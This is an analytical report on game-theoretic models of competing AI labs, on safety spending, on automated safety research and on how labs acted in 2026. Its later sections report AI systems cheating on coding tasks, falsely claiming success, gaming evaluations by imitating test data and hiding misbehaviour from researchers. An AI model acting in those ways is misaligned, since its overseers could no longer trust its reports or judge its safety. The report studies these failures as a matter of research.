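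Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and e is 1. Its safety level is then only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is 70 percent. With a lead of 1 or more, the team could be completely safe. If e were 0.5, a lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of 0.6, since the second team would gain less from a risky win.

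The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the case where e is 1 and μ is 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. When every team's capability is known, the risk rises because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race, so the winner has a smaller lead to use for safety.

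Risk also rises when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. Teams without this information all choose the same moderate level of safety, but a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions.

Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. With μ at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

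### More firms, and more money for each firm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Investing in safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in "doom", the paper's term for a catastrophe that harms every firm.

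If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, because a firm that slows down may lose the prize to a rival as well as losing time. A single firm would lose only time. With more firms, AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

When more than a critical number of firms compete, AGI becomes so dangerous that a firm can expect to lose by achieving it, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, if safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe costs each firm $200 billion, then losing the race doesn't spare a firm the $200 billion loss, but winning earns it $100 billion if AGI turns out to be safe.

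| Chance of doom | Expected payoff if the firm wins | Expected payoff if its rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +$40 billion | −$40 billion |
| 40% | −$20 billion | −$80 billion |

At 40 percent, both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a firm believes its rival will build it anyway, winning is still worth $60 billion more than losing. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this is one reason a firm might ask for rules that bind the whole industry while it continues to race.

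Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes doom less likely if the number of firms is below a critical number, and more likely if it is above that number.

The value of time is a likely explanation. Suppose a firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year and could shorten the wait for AGI by a tenth.

- Below the critical number, suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm on average. If AGI is ten years away, shortening the wait is worth about $3.9 billion today. If extra resources have already brought AGI to within two years, shortening the wait is worth only about $1.6 billion. A richer firm therefore gains less from additional speed and can put more into safety.
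- Above the critical number, suppose AGI is worth minus $100 billion on average. Shortening the wait then costs the firm $3.9 billion if AGI is ten years away, but only $1.6 billion if it is two years away. This cost discourages firms from speeding up, and it shrinks as they get richer.

High profits could therefore make labs safer when they have few competitors and more dangerous when they have many. Nobody knows whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number of competitors, because that number depends on the size of the prize, the chance of doom and how well safety spending works.

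A new lab may also bring its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies this case in a calibrated model of the period when AI speeds up its own development, and finds that more competition makes a lab less willing to wait. The model measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is the sum of each month's chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A lab would accept one more month of delay only if the cumulative hazard fell by at least 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four.

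This result assumes that adding labs doesn't raise the industry's total hazard when all labs move at the same speed. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as more of them join. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that the risk of catastrophe can be highest with two competing developers, if the prize for winning is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. A single developer would be more careful than two. In this model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless developer, and looser restrictions make a developer's technology stronger. In the simplest version, a developer that makes its technology 10 percent stronger than its rivals' raises its chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points if it has one rival,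 but by only 0.9 points if it has nine. It therefore has less reason to be the most reckless when it has many rivals.

The number of rivals may also affect whether they slow down when one lab does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, if there are only two labs, a small slowdown by one leads the other to slow down. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would keep without winning it. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. Below these thresholds, the rivals speed up.

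### When two firms race and when they hold back

Real labs can watch each other and change speed as they go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means keeping to the safety threshold.

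A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Each firm's profits therefore grow by α − β a year if both race and by g(α − β) a year if both pace.

For example, let g be 0.5, α be 0.3 and β be 0.1, so profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race and by 10 percent if both pace. Suppose the firms start level at the safety threshold, discount future profits at 25 percent a year, and face a constant hazard λ whenever either is above the threshold. For each dollar of current yearly profit, a firm is worth

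pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 0.15, or about $6.70

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ)

where r is the discount rate. Racing adds 10 percentage points to growth, so both firms prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is 10 percent a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $10.00 | $6.70 | Only racing |
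| 12% a year | $5.90 | $6.70 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | $4.00 | $6.70 | Only pacing |

An equilibrium is a pair of plans where neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. At a hazard of 12 percent, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but racing is also an equilibrium. If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down from a level start doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival still goes above the threshold. The firm would only fall behind, so it races too.

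Pacing can also last at 12 percent if each firm expects the other to race as soon as it sees a breach. A firm that broke away would then have no time to build a lead, and its value would be $5.90 instead of $6.70.

Racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 15 percent in this example. A firm that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold can avoid all danger for a while by pacing while its rival catches up. But it gives up some of its own growth while its rival continues at full speed, so it loses 15 percent a year instead of the 10 percent it would lose if both slowed down. If the hazard is above 15 percent, the leader prefers to pace for a while even if its rival never will.

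Greater danger therefore makes firms more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the race. In that paper's model, the loss is part of every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. It doesn't cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a leader that slows down reduces the danger it faces. The two models differ on whether one lab's caution changes the total risk. It probably does for a lab with a clear lead, but much less for one of several labs at the same level.

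Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose to 0.8 in the example, both firms would prefer pacing at any hazard above 4 percent, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium above 6 percent. But if the hazard starts near zero and rises with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1.

Patience also makes pacing more attractive if the hazard increases as firms move further above the threshold, because much of the danger then comes later in the race. A lab that urgently needs cash gives less weight to later years, so a cash shortage could lead it to race as well as to cut its safety budget.

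### How secrecy affects a truce

A firm may keep its best model secret for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a version in which a model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay. A firm that starts racing can then build a lead before its rival notices.

The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the hazard. In the example, it is about 3.2 years if the hazard is 12 percent, but about eight months if the hazard is 10.5 percent, because pacing is then barely better than racing. Above 15 percent, pacing can last with any delay, though two firms that start level could also end up racing. Below 10 percent, no amount of openness makes pacing last.

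Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay by tracking models before release. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to choose a lower one, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, which lets each deter the other from racing. Openness is therefore more likely to help if labs have already agreed to hold back and need to check on each other. Without such an agreement, it might just show them how close the race is.

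### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

Competition can also affect how long a lab tests a finished model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a product that may be dangerous. A firm can release its product now, or test it first and release it later if it passes. Releasing the product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws a dangerous one after the first period. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later.

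The table applies Choi and colleagues' formulas to two invented cases. In both, safe products yield $100 million per period across the whole market. A dangerous release costs $100 million in liability, split equally if both firms release. The products are either both safe or both dangerous.

- In the good-tests case, the chance of danger is 55 percent, tests catch every dangerous product, and a firm that releases first keeps 80 percent of the market.
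- In the weaker-tests case, the chance of danger is 59 percent, tests catch 80 percent of dangerous products, and a firm that releases first keeps 60 percent of the market.

| One firm's expected profit ($ million) | Good tests | Weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms release now | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| It releases now and its rival waits | 26.0 | 6.6 |
| It waits and its rival releases now | 9.0 | 16.4 |
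| Both firms wait | 22.5 | 9.9 |

With good tests, the firms would earn the most in total if both waited, at $22.5 million each. But each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release products that are more likely to be dangerous than safe, and each earns $17.5 million. If the first firm to release kept only 65 percent of the market, each firm would do whatever it expected its rival to do.

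This kind of race is more likely when firms' products are similar. If one firm's product is safe, a similar rival product is probably safe too, so the firms are more likely to compete for the market, and an early start is worth more. Many AI systems use similar methods or adapt the same few models, so one model's flaws may well appear in others.

With weaker tests, each firm would prefer its rival to go first. Because the products share any flaws, a firm can learn at no cost whether its own product is safe by watching its rival's release. So neither firm releases now, although both would earn more if they did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because it reduces the firms' total profit, but they also find that waiting can be better for society, since the firms pay for only part of the harm. This holds if the harm to society is large and future benefits don't count for too much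 more than present ones.

Making firms pay for more of the harm would not fully prevent early release. Even if the law set liability so that the two firms would jointly choose the best release time for society, each could still gain by going first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as those in the EU's AI Act.

### What the models leave out

Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, Choi and their colleagues, as well as Fudenberg and Koh, all leave out the possibility that a lab runs out of money. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams get their capability by luck and can't buy more. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety only once, so a firm can't move resources back to safety after its rival drops out.

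Choi and colleagues assume that testing is free and its accuracy is fixed, so a firm in their model can invest in safety only by waiting. They also assume that withdrawing a dangerous product prevents any further harm, which is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but not for an AI system that has escaped human control.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Firms choose how long to wait for safety research but can't pay for it, which is the model's most important omission. The model therefore applies to safety investment only in the form of delay, and doesn't predict how much a lab will spend on safety.

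Their formulas still suggest how competition might affect that budget. Suppose the firms in the example could pay to raise g from 0.5 to 0.6. If both were pacing, each firm's value would rise from 6.7 to 7.7 times its current yearly profit, because faster safety work would let them develop faster too. A firm acting alone would pay up to about one year's profit for this improvement, although it would be worth twice that to the two firms together. The firm would pay less if it hoped its rival would do the work.

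If both firms were racing, they would be above the threshold even with faster safety work (a higher g). Faster safety work would therefore not benefit them if the hazard were constant, but it would have some value if the hazard rose with the distance above the threshold.

Racing firms might therefore spend less on safety research, which would make a truce harder to reach. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.3, both firms would prefer pacing only at hazards above 14 percent. At a hazard of 12 percent, where either racing or pacing had been possible, racing would then be the only possible outcome.

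## What changes when AI does the research itself?

When AI systems do nearly all AI research, a lab's main input is computing power instead of staff. Safety work then needs the same chips that the lab uses to serve customers and do capability research, and the lab loses more progress with each month of delay because research moves faster. In economic models of this period, competing labs develop much faster than they would if they set a common pace, even when all of them have to spend more on safety. How much faster depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check, especially about how productive safety research would be.

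### Chips in place of researchers

A lab that has automated its research can add a researcher by running another copy of a model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that its AI research agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while its human safety researchers earned $150 an hour. The $4 excludes the computing power for the experiments the agents run.

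Safety researchers today can read papers and plan experiments without using many chips. In an automated lab, even this work would require chips that the lab could otherwise use to serve customers or improve its next model.

Each month of delay also sets a lab back further once AI does the research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to surpassing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls this the takeoff period and uses the same model of it in three papers. In the model, the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half only about three, because better AI speeds up research. An average month in the second half therefore brings about five times as much progress as one in the first, so a lab would fall much further behind if it paused late than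 if it paused early for the same length of time.

### How safety research works in Gan's model

Gan assumes that a lab in the model, at full speed, gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety research therefore gets about 9 percent of research computing, compared with the 6 percent that Anthropic estimated for one week of July 2026.

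The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, or monthly chance, is

hazard = (a + b · v) · exp(−S)

Here a is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use for a month, b is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and v is the speed of progress. Both a and b rise with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers the danger of every later model. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard over the takeoff period.

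Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month at full speed. The lab can speed this up by giving safety a larger share of its computing power:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(safety share / 5%)

The constant 0.5 means that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated chips, because a lab also learns by studying the models it already runs. The square root means that extra computing has diminishing returns. The table applies the formula to several shares.

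| Safety share | Learning speed | Months of learning needed to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 45% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

In this model, quadrupling safety's share of computing power, from 5 to 20 percent, makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Extra computing power is a poor substitute for time, so slowing down can do more for safety than a bigger safety budget.

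Slowing down also adds risk, because each dangerous model stays in use for more months. It helps only if the lab learns enough in the extra time to offset that risk. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would raise the overall risk, and even labs that coordinated their pace would go as fast as they could.

### Three labs in a race

In Gan's model of competition, three labs choose how much computing power to give to capability research, while safety's share stays at 5 percent. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A common rule gives every lab the same research share, set to maximise their combined expected value.

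| | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab with two rivals accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Fear of losing the prize accounts for 0.075 of this threshold, and the hazard externality accounts for another 0.005, since each lab counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates. The remaining 0.0025 is the ordinary cost of waiting a month for money. Only this cost remains under the common rule, because a delay that applies to everyone leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged.

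The contest and the hazard externality make each other worse. Without the contest, labs would devote 0.33 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the risk would be 12 percent. With the contest but without the externality, the share would be 3.1 percent and the risk 33 percent. The share gets as high as 50 percent only when both are present.

One careful lab cannot reduce the risk much on its own. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

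Labs respond to larger safety budgets by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If every lab has to give 25 percent of its computing power to safety, labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent and the risk falls to 54 percent. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept their research share at 50 percent. If labs also follow a common rule on research, the risk is 4 percent.

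The AI Futures Project suggests requiring at least 25 percent for safety and at least 70 percent for outside customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. For those shares, Gan's formulas give a takeoff period of about 33 months and a risk of about 12 percent. Most of the drop in risk from 54 percent comes from the minimum for customers, which stops labs from moving customers' chips into the race.

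Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### How far to trust the race results

The 75 percent is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project gives the figure "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how hard it is to align AI, or make it pursue the goals its developers intend. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

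Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Because the model assumes this level of racing, it can't be used to predict whether real labs would race this hard. If the contest were half as strong, labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, the takeoff period would last 29 months and the risk would be 49 percent.

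We can learn even less from the model about how much labs would choose to spend on safety, because it fixes the safety share. It also gives labs no income from customers during the takeoff period. In the case with a 25 percent safety share, labs put all their other chips into research and serve no customers, which a lab with bills to pay could hardly do. If labs could choose their safety share in this model, they would move chips from serving customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing.

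The 69-month figure depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout. A lab would then have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power at the end as at the start, which is why 0.06 percent could be enough to finish the research. Growth that fast for almost six years seems unlikely, particularly if labs had slowed down and needed fewer chips.

If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, labs won't choose a 50 percent research share at any strength of contest. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the period to nine months, labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research.

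The comparison between racing and a common rule is more reliable than any of the percentages. In every case Gan reports, removing the race lowers the risk, though by less when the assumed danger is small. The prediction that labs would respond to more safety work by speeding up is plausible but untested.

### Should customers or research give up the chips?

Gan compares these two sources of extra computing power for safety from the viewpoint of a regulator who wants to reduce the risk as much as possible while limiting the services customers lose.

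Taking the chips from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models. If the chips come from capability research instead, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. The takeoff period also ends later, so customers wait longer to get the chips that capability research will no longer need. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, or three days.

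Taking a chip from research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking one from customers, because slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it may also reduce the value customers receive by more, depending on how many of the freed chips they can use later. The losses below are measured on an index of that value.

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Cost to customers | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
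|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can later use 95% of all computing | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers can later use only 45% | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The break-even point is where customers could use 63.5 percent of the lab's computing power after the takeoff period. Above that share, delay would cost customers a lot, so it is cheaper to take the chips from them now. Below it, taking the chips from research is cheaper.

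In Gan's main example, when the lab does safety work matters more than whether the chips for it come from customers or research. Suppose customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. If the lab spreads the extra safety work evenly, its safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it does most of the work early, customers lose the same amount, but the risk falls to 51 percent. Taking some chips from research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

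Early safety work is worth more because it protects against all later danger. It also costs less, since an hour of computing is worth less to customers before the models improve. In the best schedule, safety starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5 percent by the time half the capability gain has happened.

The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to how quickly extra service loses value to customers. It falls to 36.5 percent if each extra unit is worth as much as the last, and rises to 240 percent if that value falls faster than Gan assumes. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, research would be the cheaper source in the second case, no matter how many chips customers could use.

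The answer also depends on how much computing power capability research takes at the start. If its share is above about 64 percent, research is again the better source of computing power for safety work in every case, because slowing research by a percentage point causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending in early 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work should come out of capability research. But capability research accounts for only part of that 73 percent, so its share could be below 64 percent. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, research takes about 60 percent, which would support the opposite conclusion.

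A lab would divide its chips differently from how a regulator would, because it cares about its own revenue and its lead. A lab short of cash would try to protect the chips that serve paying customers, while one in a close race would try to protect those used for capability research. A lab in both situations would have strong reasons to keep the share for safety research small, even if it knew that research was valuable.

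### Can safety research speed up as much as capability research?

Gan assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the takeoff period but safety research no more productive. If AI also speeds up safety research, the risk is lower. In the race model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed, or to 66 percent once they responded by racing faster. If safety research were 25 percent less productive, the risk would rise to 89 percent.

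A regulator would also need to know how productive safety research is before making promises about safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a limit of about 1 percent on the monthly hazard and a limit of one year on delay. Without any safety work, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit. Lowering it to the limit would take 17.2 months even if every chip worked on safety at the assumed productivity, and the lab would have only 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no schedule could meet both limits.

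In one schedule that can meet both limits, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops AI at the original speed. A lab that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can match the original research with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If safety research is just productive enough for this schedule to meet both limits, and the lab uses all its spare chips for safety, the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

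The main reason to expect safety research to lag behind capability research is that its results are harder to measure. A capability researcher can usually run a benchmark and see whether a change worked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of an AI that hides its misbehaviour, so researchers cannot tell whether it has become safer.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this argument. It distinguishes tasks whose answers experts can check, such as proving a theorem, from tasks where human judgement is systematically unreliable. Deciding whether a powerful AI is safe enough to use involves many tasks of the second kind. Researchers can't test the AI by running it where it could do serious harm, so they have to judge what safer, indirect tests imply.

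Automating research may make it harder to judge how much several safety tests show together. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10 percent. AI systems that share training data and methods may make the same mistakes more often than a group of human researchers would.

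Training could also make the mistakes harder to find. If a lab rewards AI systems for research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of its attempts. People can still catch many such errors, but these tasks are much easier to check than an argument that a future AI is safe.

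The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten known problems to work on, including deception, flattering users and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them and built on each other's results. A separate program scored the models and rejected changes that clearly damaged their general abilities.

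The agents reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen. Most also held up in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the results with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who worked on seven of the problems for up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents at $4 an hour each would cost about $130 for that time, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

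The comparison favours the agents, however, because the human researchers submitted an idea but could not test and improve it. The best AI result was also the highest of roughly 150 scores, so luck probably raised it somewhat. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data that imitated the test. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs where they detected cheating.

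More importantly, they chose problems for which good tests already existed. The experiment shows that AI can now speed up this kind of safety research at low cost. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with problems that lack such tests, so the result doesn't contradict them. When the agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others, which suggests that research can easily go wrong when the measure is too narrow.

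Cheap AI labour could still help some safety research more than it helps capability research. A theoretical argument about AI control may need a lot of thought but few experiments, whereas testing a new way to train large models can require thousands of chips. But theoretical work is also among the hardest to check.

Labs may automate the measurable parts of safety research quickly and fall behind on the rest. Commercial incentives could make this worse, because a better score on a deception test is easier to show customers than progress on controlling an AI that does not exist yet.

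It may also become harder to tell how much computing power goes to safety. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them. It suggests requiring labs to publish the code and results of work that counts towards a required minimum of safety research, with limited exceptions. A lab would then have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, since its rivals would share the benefit. But labs might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

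### Less spending can mean more safety

The decision rule from the start can show what happens if AI makes safety work more productive. For an automated lab in a race, each dollar of safety spending cost $20 in total, the dollar itself plus $19 in lost time (d = 19). The table varies d and k, the effectiveness of safety spending. All the inputs are still invented.

| Case | k | d | Safety spending | Probability of an accident that remains |
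|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation with a race | 0.02 | 19 | about $115 million | 1% |
| Safety work is twice as effective | 0.04 | 19 | about $75 million | 0.5% |
| Safety work is twice as effective, but safety spending costs twice as much | 0.04 | 39 | about $58 million | 1% |
| Safety work is half as effective | 0.01 | 19 | about $161 million | 2% |

When safety work becomes twice as effective, the lab cuts its safety spending by about a third and the risk still halves. When safety work becomes half as effective, the lab spends more on it, but the risk still doubles. A falling safety budget could therefore mean that a lab has become more efficient at safety work, and a rising budget could mean that its safety problems have become harder.

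Faster research may also raise the cost of delay. If that doubled the total cost of each dollar spent on safety to $40, it would cancel the benefit of more effective safety work. The lab would spend half as much on safety as before and face the same risk.

A lab could also overestimate how effective its automated safety work is, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. Suppose it believes k has doubled to 0.04 when it is still 0.02. It would cut its safety spending to $75 million and expect a 0.5 percent chance of an accident, but the true chance would be about 2.2 percent. Neither the lab nor an auditor checking its spending would notice the error unless someone independently tested whether the safety work was reducing the danger.

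## How have labs behaved as AI has taken over more of their research?

By late 2026, AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, though people still did the most important parts. That autumn, the heads of several large labs called for slower development, and some labs let in outside evaluators or delayed their own work, but no lab has shown that it slowed its capability research overall. Anthropic had previously promised to hold back dangerous models whatever its rivals did, but it weakened that promise earlier in the year.

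### How far automation had gone

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They examined test results, computing use and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic had improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The estimate covers only tasks with clear answers, and progress may have been different on tasks without them.

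METR based the figure on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The lower figure may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

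METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic had therefore not reached rapid full automation, and its conduct so far can only suggest how a lab would behave after reaching it.

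In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument assumes that models improve through better methods and more computing power, and that only the improvement in methods has sped up. If methods used to provide 60 percent of progress and computing power 40 percent, methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, labour must become about seven times as productive (2.7 squared).

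Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which rises to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Their agreement with Cotra's estimate is only weak support for it, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey partly for this reason.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it wrote that it had met it. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what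 it had observed from current models. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's progress has sped up too. In November it published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The data do not show how much of this came from AI, because better ideas from people or more computing power would also lower the loss.

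### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not commit any company to using those tools to slow down.

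Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs must improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. Amodei proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

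*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both responded favourably to the call. Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. The labs gave up almost nothing by endorsing it, since none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training, and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

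The waiting period would delay research more as automation advanced. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research, but a lab has to wait 90 days to use it. In those 90 days the lab does work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the rule delays the next model by 45 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the delay is 81 days.

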